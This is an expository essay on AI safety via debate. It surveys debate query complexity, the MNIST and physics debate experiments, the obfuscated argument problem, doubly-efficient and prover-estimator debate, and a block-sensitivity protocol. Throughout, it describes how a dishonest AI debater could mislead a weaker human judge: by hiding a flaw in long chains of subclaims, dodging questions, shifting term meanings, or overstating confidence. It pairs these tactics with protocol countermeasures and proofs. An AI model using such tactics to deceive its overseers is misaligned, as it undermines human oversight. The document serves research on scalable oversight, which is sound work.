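A polynomial-time judge might still have to read more than any person could. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore count the bits that the judge reads. They consider a function f that takes n bits and returns 0 or 1. Both debaters know the input. The judge can look up individual bits of the input and the debate transcript, choosing each one based on the bits already read. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest ℓ for which there is a debate where the judge reads at most ℓ bits and the honest debater can always force the correct verdict. The transcript can be any length.

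Their main upper bound uses cross-examination on a circuit, a network of gates that each compute one bit from two others. An AND gate, for example, returns 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If a circuit C computes f, then:

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size(C)) + 3

where size(C) is the number of gates. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice, who argues that f(x) = 0, writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob writes the address of a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. If Alice has given the final gate the value 1, he can name that gate instead, since it contradicts her claim.
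3. The judge reads the address, Alice's value for that gate and the two bits that feed it. Where one of those bits belongs to the question, the judge reads it from the question itself, so Alice cannot misreport it.

For a circuit of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) gates, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 give a gate's address and three are needed for the check. Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit.

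Suppose the true answer is 1 and Alice has written 0 at the final gate. The first gate she got wrong, in the order the circuit computes them, has correct inputs. Its value therefore cannot follow from its inputs, and Bob wins by naming it. If Alice has filled in every gate correctly, Bob has no such gate to name.

In another protocol, the judge reads at most depth(C) + 1 bits, where depth(C) is the largest number of gates on any path from the question to the output. The debaters start at the output and take turns choosing which input to follow back, and the judge reads their choices and one bit of the question. The bound is small for shallow circuits but can be large for deep ones. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, this protocol requires up to 1,001 bits, while cross-examination requires about 23.

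Cross-examination can also replace most of the judge's own work. Take any ordinary debate with a polynomial-time judge. After the debate, Alice writes out the computation by which the judge would reach a verdict, and Bob points to an error in it. If a circuit for that computation has nᶜ gates, the judge reads about c·log₂ n + 3 bits. This gives one direction of the main theorem:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

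The suffix "/poly" allows the judge a polynomial amount of extra information that may depend on the question's length but not its content. For the other direction, suppose a judge reads at most a·log₂ n bits. Each bit has two possible values, so across all possible debates the judge can look at fewer than nᵃ places. The debaters can leave out the rounds the judge would never look at, and a table of polynomial size can list all the judge's instructions. This leaves an ordinary debate of polynomial length, so the problem it decides is in PSPACE/poly.

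The same counting gives a lower bound on how many bits the judge must read. If f depends on all n bits of its input, the judge must read each of them in some possible debate. A judge who reads ℓ bits per debate can read fewer than 2^ℓ different bits across all possible debates, so ℓ must exceed log₂ n. A judge who tosses coins and may err a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

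*Debate is efficient with your time* is too optimistic in concluding that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. Twenty is roughly the minimum for a function that depends on every bit, while the upper bound also depends on the size of the circuit. For a circuit with n² gates, where n is the input length, the upper bound is about 43 queries. That is still very few, but a much stronger lower bound would be hard to prove. Proving that some problem in NP needs log₂ n + 6 queries would also prove that it needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best known lower bound of this kind is about 5n.

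An earlier theorem by Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor seems to require even less reading. As Drucker reports, they proved that for any problem in PSPACE, a judge who tosses coins need read only a constant number of bits of the debate. However, reading the question doesn't count towards this limit, and the judge only has to catch a false claim with some fixed probability. The proof also relies on the PCP theorem, a result about spot-checking written proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that the PCP theorem fails when a computation can consult a black box, so the debate result offers no comparable guarantee for tasks that depend on human judgement.

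Counting bits is also a poor way to measure human effort. Reading one gate's value takes no thought, but deciding whether a clause is harmless might take a lawyer an afternoon. The result shows that the judge can settle a huge computation by checking one small part of it, but not that a person will find that part easy to judge.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

In 2018, language models could not yet hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Both debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the few pixels they revealed. The judge was a neural network already trained to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen nonzero pixels.

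One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing nonzero pixels, which they could choose but not alter. The judge then compared its scores for the two digits. A search program with full access to the judge chose each move by trying 10,000 continuations, so both debaters played close to their best without any training.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
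|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Without commitment, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could change its claim during the game. With commitment, it had to name its digit before the first pixel. The researchers played nine games for each image, one for every possible lie, and counted the image as a loss for honesty if any of the nine lies won. The liar could therefore still use its best lie, but it could no longer switch to another one partway through. This let the honest debater choose pixels that distinguish, say, a 4 from a 9, without having to rule out the other eight digits at the same time. Cross-examination has the same advantage, because the opponent can aim questions at an account the liar has already committed to.

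The experiment gives encouraging evidence that competition can help a weak judge, but it does not demonstrate soundness. Even with six pixels and commitment, the liar won on about one image in nine. Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this was because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. The honest debater could see blank spots where an 8 would have ink, and showing one to the judge would have refuted many claims of an 8. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the judge always decides the final position correctly.

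### An opponent who always finds the flaw

The honest debater in these protocols must know where to direct the judge. Bob has to know which half contains the false prime, which gate has the wrong value or which page contains the clause. With unlimited computing power he can always find out, but a real system may not be able to. In the formula game with 100 variables, choosing even the first move correctly could require a search through 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

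A debate protocol with zero soundness error against a perfect opponent can have a soundness error close to one against an imperfect opponent. Suppose Alice's account of a trillion-step computation contains a single false step and Bob cannot tell where it is. If he guesses which half contains the error each time the computation is halved, his chance of reaching the false step is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. With cross-examination on a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, a random guess finds a single wrong gate about one time in a million. Alice wins almost every time in both cases, although Bob is honest and the judge makes no mistake.

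Irving and colleagues wanted debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger liar could tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Training one model to debate itself makes the two sides equal, but the liar can still win with an obfuscated argument, in which neither debater knows where the flaw is. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a case in which Alice answers a long list of subquestions, exactly one answer is wrong, and neither debater knows which. To be sure of finding the wrong answer, Bob would have to check the entire list, which may be far more work than either debater can do.

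## Why does the guarantee fail when the debaters' computing power is limited?

A debater with limited computing power may know that a conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong, so the judge has nothing to check. Irving and others pointed this out early on, but researchers saw how easily a liar can exploit it only when they held debates between people in 2019 and 2020.

### Physics debates with human judges

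Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran the first of these debates at the AI company OpenAI, as they describe in *Writeup* (2020). Two people who understood a physics problem stood in for advanced AI systems. One argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a wrong one. A judge who knew less physics then had at most ten minutes to read the debate and pick a winner. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

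The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little calculation. In one, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team looked for problems that the debaters were sure about, that judges often got wrong, and that a single insight wouldn't resolve. They had also tried reading comprehension, with a judge who saw only quotations from a text, but they preferred physics because the concepts themselves were unfamiliar to the judge.

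At first the debaters took turns writing short statements. Online workers who judged the debates rushed through the transcripts, but even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. The dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or changed the subject. Over the following year the researchers added rules against one tactic after another.

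| What the dishonest debater did | New rule |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Each side lists its claims, the other objects, and the next round deals with one disputed claim |
| Made true claims that together gave a false impression | The opponent may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changed the meaning of a term to suit the moment | The opponent may cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater |
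| Returned to the same question so that the debate never ended | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next disputed claim |
| Exaggerated how certain a claim was | Debaters state probabilities, and the score rewards accuracy |

The researchers could not copy a person for cross-examination, so they devised substitutes. In one, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answers the question in place of a copy.

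The rule about probabilities stops a debater from gaining by exaggeration. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the liar puts it at 99.99%, the liar's figure looks better 98 times out of 100, so a debater trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate. Under the new scoring, the liar loses more in the other two cases than it gains in the 98.

The researchers also screened the judges. They accepted people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them.

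None of these rules solved a problem that first appeared in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes argued both sides. As the honest debater, she knew that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that water squirts further from one pipe. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

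### An error that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call this the obfuscated argument problem. It arises when a false argument has four features:

1. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
2. A small number of wrong steps is enough to make the argument fail.
3. There are so many steps that a random search would probably miss the wrong ones.
4. Neither debater knows which steps are wrong.

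Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, which are far harder to find. If Alice claims that the number is prime, Bob immediately knows she is wrong.

Alice can still turn this easy question into 100 hard ones. If the number is a product of two primes, one of them is no larger than the number's square root. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into 100 intervals so that, as far as either debater can tell, the factor is equally likely to be in any of them. For each interval, she makes a subclaim that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these subclaims is false, and Bob has to choose which one to dispute. If he guesses, his chance of being right is 1 in 100.

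The debate continues even if Bob chooses the right interval, because the judge cannot check a whole interval either. Alice divides the disputed interval into another 100 parts, and Bob's chance of guessing right twice is 1 in 10,000. The range up to the square root contains more than 10³⁰⁸ numbers, so narrowing it to a single number would take about 155 rounds. If Bob could reliably pick the right interval each time, he would have found the factor.

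If the judge can check each subclaim directly, Bob can ask for more checks. If he picks k of 100 subclaims at random, he finds the single false one with probability k/100, so he needs 90 checks for a 90% chance, and checking the whole list would be simpler. His odds are much better if the argument fails only when it contains many errors. With ten false subclaims among the 100, ten random checks find at least one about 67% of the time. This is why Barnes and Christiano conclude that an overseer can trust only arguments that are short enough to search, or robust enough to stay correct unless they contain many errors.

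Alice doesn't need to know where the error is in order to hide it. Take any claim X, and let B be a statement that both debaters think has an even chance of being true. She replaces X with two subclaims:

B ⇒ X

(B ⇒ X) ⇒ X

The arrow means "if … then", which is false only when the first part is true and the second is false. Together the two subclaims imply X. If X is true, both are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false. She can split each subclaim again with a new statement of the same kind. After seven rounds she has 128 subclaims, and after 20 rounds more than a million, still with exactly one false subclaim if X is false.

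In ordinary language, the dishonest debater uses a less mechanical method, picking a plausible subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After repeating this many times, the debater usually has several false subclaims that sound reasonable and can easily use them to argue for the false answer. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so their evidence shows that a skilled debater can easily use the tactic, but not how often it would succeed.

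### Why rejecting these arguments also rejects true ones

A judge could reject any long argument if the opponent insists that it contains an error somewhere. But then a dishonest Bob could defeat every long true argument by saying the same thing. In the prime number example, the honest debater also gives a proof in two parts. One part proves a lemma, and the other proves that the quick test is correct if the lemma holds. The dishonest debater can reply that one of the parts must be wrong, without saying which.

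Suppose the judge checks one random subclaim out of 100 and, if it is correct, accepts the argument with probability q. She accepts a true argument with probability q and an argument with one incorrect subclaim with probability 0.99q. These probabilities differ by at most one percentage point for any q. Lowering q makes her accept fewer false arguments but reject more true ones, and raising q does the opposite. She can avoid this tradeoff only by checking a large part of the argument.

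Barnes and Christiano doubt that the prime number example would fool anyone, since the honest debater could explain to the judge that testing for primes is easy and finding factors is hard. If so, failing to find an error in the proof about primes is good evidence that it contains none, while failing to find a factor shows very little. The physics arguments are harder to tell apart. When the researchers mapped out two honest arguments, less than half of the structure already contained about 30 claims. The debaters often disagreed so little about individual claims that the judge would have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

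The obvious next step, Barnes and Christiano agree, is to let the honest debater start a debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated, but they worry that the debater's reasons may be hard to convey. For example, a physicist may distrust an approach because similar ones became messy in many earlier problems. That is a good reason for the physicist, but a judge without the same experience cannot check it step by step.

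### Doubly-efficient debate

A dishonest debater cannot hide an error in an argument short enough for the honest debater to work through completely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built their 2023 protocol on this idea and proved that the protocol is sound even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power and the honest one does not.

The debate is about a procedure C that takes T steps, some of which require an answer from the human judge, the oracle O. Alice claims that C^O(x) = 1, and Bob denies it. The debate is a cross-examination, like the one over the 200-page contract. Alice writes a transcript of the computation in which she predicts each of the judge's answers. Bob disputes one step, and the judge checks it by answering at most one question herself. Alice wins if the step is correct, and otherwise Bob wins.

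The honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power. If Alice is honest, she runs C once and records each step in a transcript. If Bob is honest, he runs C himself and compares his transcript with hers, and the first difference is a wrong step. Extra computing power doesn't help a liar, because a transcript with a false result must differ from the correct one somewhere, wherever the liar puts the error.

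The theorem for a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question has these bounds:

honest debater's time: O(T log T)

judge's time: O(l log T)

questions to the judge: O(1)

Here l is the length of a question to the judge, and O(…) means "at most a fixed multiple of". The honest debater always wins, so the soundness error is zero. The judge answers at most one question regardless of T, even if the procedure contains a million.

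The definition requires a single honest strategy that works against every dishonest opponent, which is a stronger requirement than allowing a different honest strategy for each opponent. Under this definition, Alice can't use the argument about prime factors, because the judge can't check the step "This interval contains no factor." Alice would have to write out the search through the interval, which would make the procedure far too long for an honest debater to run.

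During training, the AI systems predict the judge's answers themselves, and people answer only the questions the judge has to ask. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run the debate without people and trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

### When the judge's answers vary

Two lawyers may disagree about the same clause. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore give a second version, in which the oracle answers yes with some probability, as if someone chose a person at random and asked for an opinion. Alice must now predict probabilities, and small errors can add up over a long computation. The theorem excludes computations that are too sensitive to such errors. A computation C is K-Lipschitz at the oracle O if, for every other oracle O′, the following holds for all inputs x:

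|Pr[C^O(x) = 1] − Pr[C^O′(x) = 1]| < K · max |Pr[O(z) = 1] − Pr[O′(z) = 1]|

The maximum is over all questions z. In words, if no answer's probability changes by more than some small amount, the probability of the final result changes by less than K times that amount.

An opinion poll of 1,000 people who would all answer no illustrates the difference. If C reports the answer of one person picked at random, raising everyone's chance of saying yes to 0.1% raises the chance that C reports a yes from zero to only 0.1%, so K is about 1. If C instead reports whether the number of yes answers is odd, the same change raises the chance of "odd" from zero to about 43%, so K must be more than 400. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to compute such a result from human answers, since one person's error can reverse it.

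The protocol sets d = ⌈150K⌉, which is 150K rounded up to a whole number. For each step:

1. Alice states the probability p that the result of the step is 1.
2. Each debater questions a separate copy of the other, which supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, z.
3. The result of the step is 1 if z ≤ p, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks p is wrong. The judge then collects r = 192d² ln 100 fresh answers to the question and compares the share of ones with p. She rejects Alice's claim if they differ by at least 1/(4d), and accepts it otherwise.

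If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step decides it. Step 2 prevents rigging because z is uniformly random as long as one of the two numbers is random and independent of the other. For instance, with p = 0.75 and the numbers 0.62 and 0.55, the sum is 1.17, z is 0.17, and the result of the step is 1.

Alice can tell small lies that go unnoticed. The Lipschitz condition limits how much these can change the result, while Bob will probably notice a large lie and the judge's sample will probably confirm it. The proof bounds the chance that the judge accepts a false claim by adding four terms:

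1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5

The first is the chance that an honest run of C gives the wrong result. The second covers Alice's small lies, the third covers a large lie that Bob or the judge misses, and the fourth covers the chance that Bob disputes a correct step. If the claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking a majority vote reduces both errors to around 1%.

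### Twenty million judgements

The number of answers the judge must collect does not depend on the length of the computation, but the constant is large. For K = 1:

d = 150

r = 192 × 150² × ln 100 = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

The judge needs so many because the proof requires her to measure a probability to within 1/1,200, with at most a 2% chance of failure. A tighter standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, would reduce the number to about 3.3 million for the same precision. The number grows with the square of K, so the protocol's formula gives about two billion for K = 10.

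The judge could instead carry out C herself, using one human answer for each step that needs one. For K = 1, a debate that ends in a challenge saves human effort only if C contains more than about 20 million such steps. Few legal contracts would need nearly that many. If all 130 repetitions ended in a challenge, the judge would need about 2.6 billion answers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked their proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can verify. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* covers the protocol's correctness and the number of questions each party asks, but not memory use. The checked version has different constants, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust when in doubt. The figure of 20 million is therefore best read as the scale of the published protocol, not the minimum for any protocol. It still shows that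 "a constant number of human judgements" can be more than anyone could collect.

The honest debaters also have to sample, estimating the probability at every step from 192d² ln(100T) simulated answers. With K = 1 and a million steps, they need about 80 million simulated answers per step, or 80 trillion in all. A language model that can output the probability directly might avoid this sampling, but its estimates would have to be accurate to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

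### The whole argument has to be written out

In the examples so far, the debaters start with a procedure to follow, but an overseer often has only a question, such as whether caffeine helps students learn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cover this case by letting Alice begin with a witness, a text that supports her answer. For the caffeine question, the witness would be a plan for reviewing the research, with a justification of each part. The procedure C then checks the justification and carries out the plan, and the debate proceeds as before.

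The protocol with a witness takes almost the same amount of work, not counting the search for the witness. If the claim is false, no witness will pass, so an honest Bob can defeat whatever Alice submits. If the claim is true but Alice can't find a suitable witness, she may still lose. The protocol therefore settles questions for which somebody can write out a complete argument that people could check, given enough time.

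According to Barnes and Christiano, debaters with unlimited computing power can settle every question in NEXP, but an overseer can trust only answers in MA when the debaters are limited to polynomial time. MA is the class of problems where a prover sends one proof of polynomial length and a verifier checks it in polynomial time, with the help of coin tosses.

This restriction is serious because an expert's reasons may be much shorter than any explanation a layperson could check. An AI system that has learned from millions of contracts might recognise a dangerous clause immediately, while a full justification would have to go through much of that experience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the human-checkable version may be only polynomially longer, but even that can be too long. If the AI system needs a million steps and the human-checkable version needs the square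 of that number, the honest debater has to write a trillion steps, which would take more than 30 years at a thousand steps a second.

Recursion was supposed to let Alice defend a long argument without writing all of it out. She would write only a short argument, Bob would pick a step, and Alice would expand that step into smaller ones, repeating until they reached a step the judge could check. If the short argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 steps a human can check, the full argument has a million steps, but Alice would write only 2,000.

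The saving depends on Bob knowing which of the first 1,000 steps is wrong. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models what the AI systems know as a second oracle, which can also answer "don't know". Alice can fill her argument with steps on which this oracle answers "don't know" and claim to know the answer to each. Bob then has to expand every step to find the false one, which brings the total back to a million.

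One possible fix is for Bob to test whether Alice can answer such questions. In the prime number example, he multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. If she claims there are none in an interval where he has put one, he can prove her wrong. But she could say she doesn't know, and Bob would then need to show that his question is as hard as hers. The method also fails for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, where Bob can't make up a realistic question together with its answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later took another approach with prover-estimator debate, which allows recursion but requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims do not overturn the conclusion.

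## Which arguments can debaters of limited and similar power check soundly?

Doubly-efficient debate stays sound because Alice writes out her whole argument, but this loses the efficiency of recursion. To keep that efficiency, a protocol has to help an honest Bob who knows that Alice's conclusion is false but cannot say where she went wrong. Prover-estimator debate, first published in June 2025, lets him answer with probabilities. A simpler protocol from October 2026 lets him pick subclaims at random, with odds that depend on the structure of her argument. Both work well only for arguments that a few hidden errors could not overturn.

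### Prover-estimator debate

In earlier recursive debates, Alice split a claim into parts and Bob had to choose the faulty one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues shift this burden to Alice. Bob says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to say where he is wrong and in which direction. A debate with d splits goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability p that the answer is yes. A random draw then gives yes with probability p, and Alice earns a small starting reward if it matches her answer.
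2. Alice says whether p is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims. An agreed rule, such as "all must be true", determines the claim from their answers.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. These may depend on one another, so he can express a belief such as "exactly one of them is false".
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities gives each subclaim a provisional answer, and the rule turns these answers into a result, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said p was too low, she earns the result minus p. If she said it was too high, she earns p minus the result.
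5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the new claim. Bob's probability for it becomes the new p, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. After the last split, Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and this time the human judge supplies the result.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns. The last reward counts in full, the one before it is multiplied by a number r below 1, the one before that by r², and so on back to the starting reward of r^(d+1).

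Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob sets p = 0, because he knows the claim is false, and says that exactly one subclaim is false, with equal chances for each. Each subclaim then has a 90% probability of being true. The random draw always makes one of them false, so the result is 0, which agrees with p, and Alice earns nothing from step 4. She picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the judge finds it true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten she loses 0.9:

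0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying "too high" would also earn her nothing on average. She could gain only by finding the false subclaim, which would earn her 0.9. Bob doesn't need to find it as long as she can't.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review. A reviewer often can't find the bug in a large change to a program, but can guess where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If the code fails for a reason that neither side can identify, Bob can give low probabilities to Alice's claims about it, and she can't show which of his figures is unreasonable.

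### Why Bob can keep up with Alice

The soundness proof has to find suitable probabilities for Bob whatever Alice does. It fixes her strategy and starts Bob with equal probabilities for all 2^q combinations of answers. Suppose some small program that can consult Alice still predicts, on average over the questions, how Bob's figures differ from the truth. Bob builds that program into his own calculation and corrects his figures accordingly. Repeating this is a form of gradient descent, a standard method for improving an estimate in small steps. Known bounds on its speed show that, up to a constant factor,

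4^q / δ²

corrections are enough to leave every such program with an advantage of at most δ. Bob's probabilities are then indistinguishable from the truth for Alice, even if they are far from the truth. Each correction uses only calculations that Alice could do, so Bob's total effort is a multiple of hers.

That multiple grows very quickly with the number of subclaims. With δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 100,000 corrections for five subclaims and more than 10⁶¹ for 99, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

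Nobody can carry out the construction either, because choosing each correction requires the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the algorithm "cannot be run". They prove that a good Bob of moderate size exists, but training would have to find him from the rewards alone.

The proof also assumes that Bob has access to everything Alice can compute. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that results of this kind need some version of "B knows what A knows". He thinks this is plausible if the debaters are similar models and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context, but he would not expect it to hold if Alice were a much stronger or very different model.

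### Stability, and the error in the first proof

The same figures from Bob can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but Bob again sets p = 0 and gives each subclaim 90%. His figures are consistent, so Alice earns nothing until the judge confirms a subclaim, and then she earns only 0.1. If Bob had told the truth, she would have earned just the starting reward, r². With r = 1/2, Bob loses 0.25 by telling the truth and only 0.1 by lying, so he does better by lying. Reducing r to 1/10 lowers his loss from telling the truth to 0.01, so he does better by being honest.

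The right value of r depends on how much small lies about the subclaims can change the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if

every subclaim's probability is off by at most ε ⇒ the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρε

When a conclusion requires ten subclaims to all be true, ρ is 10, because errors of 10% in the subclaims can change the conclusion by 100%. In the corrected proof, r = 1/ρ.

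The probabilities in this condition are marginal: each is the overall chance that a subclaim is true, without assuming answers to the others. The first preprint used conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to earlier ones. The difference matters when errors occur together. Suppose a conclusion needs a majority of 99 subclaims to be true, and all of them are. Bob says there is a 1% chance that all 99 are false, and that otherwise all are true. His marginal probabilities are each off by one percentage point, and so is his probability for the conclusion. But his conditional probabilities are badly wrong, because he says the second subclaim is certain to be false if the first is.

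A definition that covers only small errors in conditional probabilities does not account for this lie. Under that definition, each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being false, regardless of which others are false, so the chance that 50 or more are false is less than one in 10⁷⁰. An argument can therefore look almost perfectly stable even though Bob can easily undermine it.

In a footnote to the version of 23 July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the way the earlier preprint defined stability led to an error in its main theorem. The last three authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error and fixed it. None of them had been an author of the first version. For a debate with d splits, the appendix now proves:

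Completeness: E[honest Alice's reward] ≥ ρ^−(d+1)

Soundness: E[Alice's reward] ≤ Pr[Alice's answer is correct] × ρ^−(d+1) + η

If Alice can answer every subclaim and each split is ρ-stable, the completeness bound holds against every Bob for all but a small share of questions. The soundness bound is an average over questions and holds for any Alice who faces a suitable Bob. Against such a Bob, an Alice who always answers wrongly earns at most η on average. Soundness doesn't require stability, so the error affected the honest prover's ability to win but not the protection against a dishonest one.

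With ρ = 4 and three splits, Alice gains as little as 1/256 from honesty, while the reward from the last round alone can be up to 1. Training would have to detect that small difference among much larger variations in reward. For the theorem to be useful here, η must be below 1/256, which in the proof means δ below about 1/1,800. Even with only five subclaims per split, Bob would then need more than three billion corrections, ignoring constant factors.

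The first version also proposed making arguments stable by backing each human judgement with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* explains that if all the evidence shares a blind spot, the pieces can all be wrong together even though each has the same error rate as before, so checking them one at a time does not reveal the problem. The main text of the July 2026 version still includes the majority-vote result and the old definition, and claims stability with ρ = 1/2. Under the marginal definition, ρ cannot be below 1 if any set of wrong answers would overturn the conclusion, since Bob can give that whole set a probability ε of being wrong together. Majority voting can limit how much an error grows from one level to the next, but cannot shrink it.

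### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who had run the physics debates, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but she did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. An overseer can always get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. In her view, the hard part had always been accepting honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones. She said the protocol didn't solve the examples in her original description of the problem. She also found the paper's title, which includes the phrase "avoiding obfuscation", a bit misleading.

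Irving agreed with her comment and said that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered to detect the problem. He said his group hoped to run more debates with human participants and build datasets to look for obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving had already written in their post that it was unresolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The paper kept its title in July 2026, although its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

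Barnes sees two ways recursive debate might still work. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She allows that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might be able to detect when debaters would easily know which part of an argument is wrong, as they would with the proof about prime testing but not with the search for factors.

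Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, suggested a test for the first possibility. Two debaters argue over whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. They can see the textbook's proof, but the judge cannot. The dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to appeal to what makes a proof natural. Pfau is unsure what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

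Barnes seems right about what the theorem shows. A protocol can stop provers from gaining by obfuscation, but the protocol also rejects some honest provers, and the theorem doesn't show how many true answers an overseer would lose.

### How many errors does a lie need?

The corrected definition of stability matches fractional block sensitivity, a quantity already known in complexity theory. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) used this quantity to design a protocol that needs no probability estimates from Bob. Their team includes Brown-Cohen and the three researchers who corrected the earlier proof.

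In the new protocol Alice answers every subclaim herself. Let f be the rule that combines the answers and z her list of answers. A set B of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing her answers on all of B would reverse the conclusion. We can picture a game of hide-and-seek in which Alice hides her false answers in a sensitive block and Bob looks at one subclaim. He wins if it belongs to the block. If both play as well as possible, and may choose at random, Bob wins with probability 1/ρ, where ρ is the fractional block sensitivity of f at z. It has two equivalent definitions:

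ρ = max Σ_B w_B, where each w_B ≥ 0 and, for every subclaim i, the weights of the blocks that contain i add up to at most 1

ρ = min Σ_i t_i, where each t_i ≥ 0 and, for every sensitive block B, the weights of the subclaims in B add up to at least 1

The first line gives Alice's best way to hide. If she picks block B with probability w_B/ρ, each subclaim is false with probability at most 1/ρ. The second line, the dual, gives Bob's best way to search. If he picks subclaim i with probability t_i/ρ, he hits each sensitive block with probability at least 1/ρ. The maximum and minimum are equal by a standard theorem about linear programs, which are optimisation problems whose goal and limits are weighted sums.

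Li and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that carries out a social science project. It claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and people have agreed to accept this if a majority of the published papers in the field are correct and support it. With 99 papers, a majority is 50. Suppose Alice says that 66 of them qualify. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of those 66 answers are lies. Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and the others a weight of 0. Every sensitive block then weighs at least 1, and the total is

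ρ = 66/17 ≈ 3.88

Bob therefore picks one of the 66 papers at random and has at least a 17/66 (about 26%) chance of finding a lie. If Alice had said that exactly 50 papers qualify, a single lie could have been enough, ρ would have been 50, and Bob's chance could have been as low as 2%.

### A round of the October 2026 protocol

Before the debate, the parties agree on the rule, the number of levels d, and a limit on ρ. Alice states her answer to the question, and each round goes as follows:

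1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and answers each of them. The rule, applied to her answers, must give the answer she has already stated for the current claim, or she loses.
2. Bob works out the fractional block sensitivity at her answers. If it is above the limit, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights t_i. It becomes the current claim.

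After d rounds, the judge answers the subclaim that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches.

If Alice's answer to the original question is false, she loses with probability at least ρ^−d, where ρ now stands for the limit. To prove this, take any round in which her answer to the current claim is false and she has passed both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims she has answered falsely. B cannot be empty, because the rule gives the right conclusion when all the answers are right. Reversing her answers on B would make them all right and so reverse the conclusion, which means that B is a sensitive block. Its weights therefore add up to at least 1, while all the weights together add up to at most ρ:

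Pr[Bob picks a subclaim in B] = Σ_{i∈B} t_i / Σ_i t_i ≥ 1/ρ

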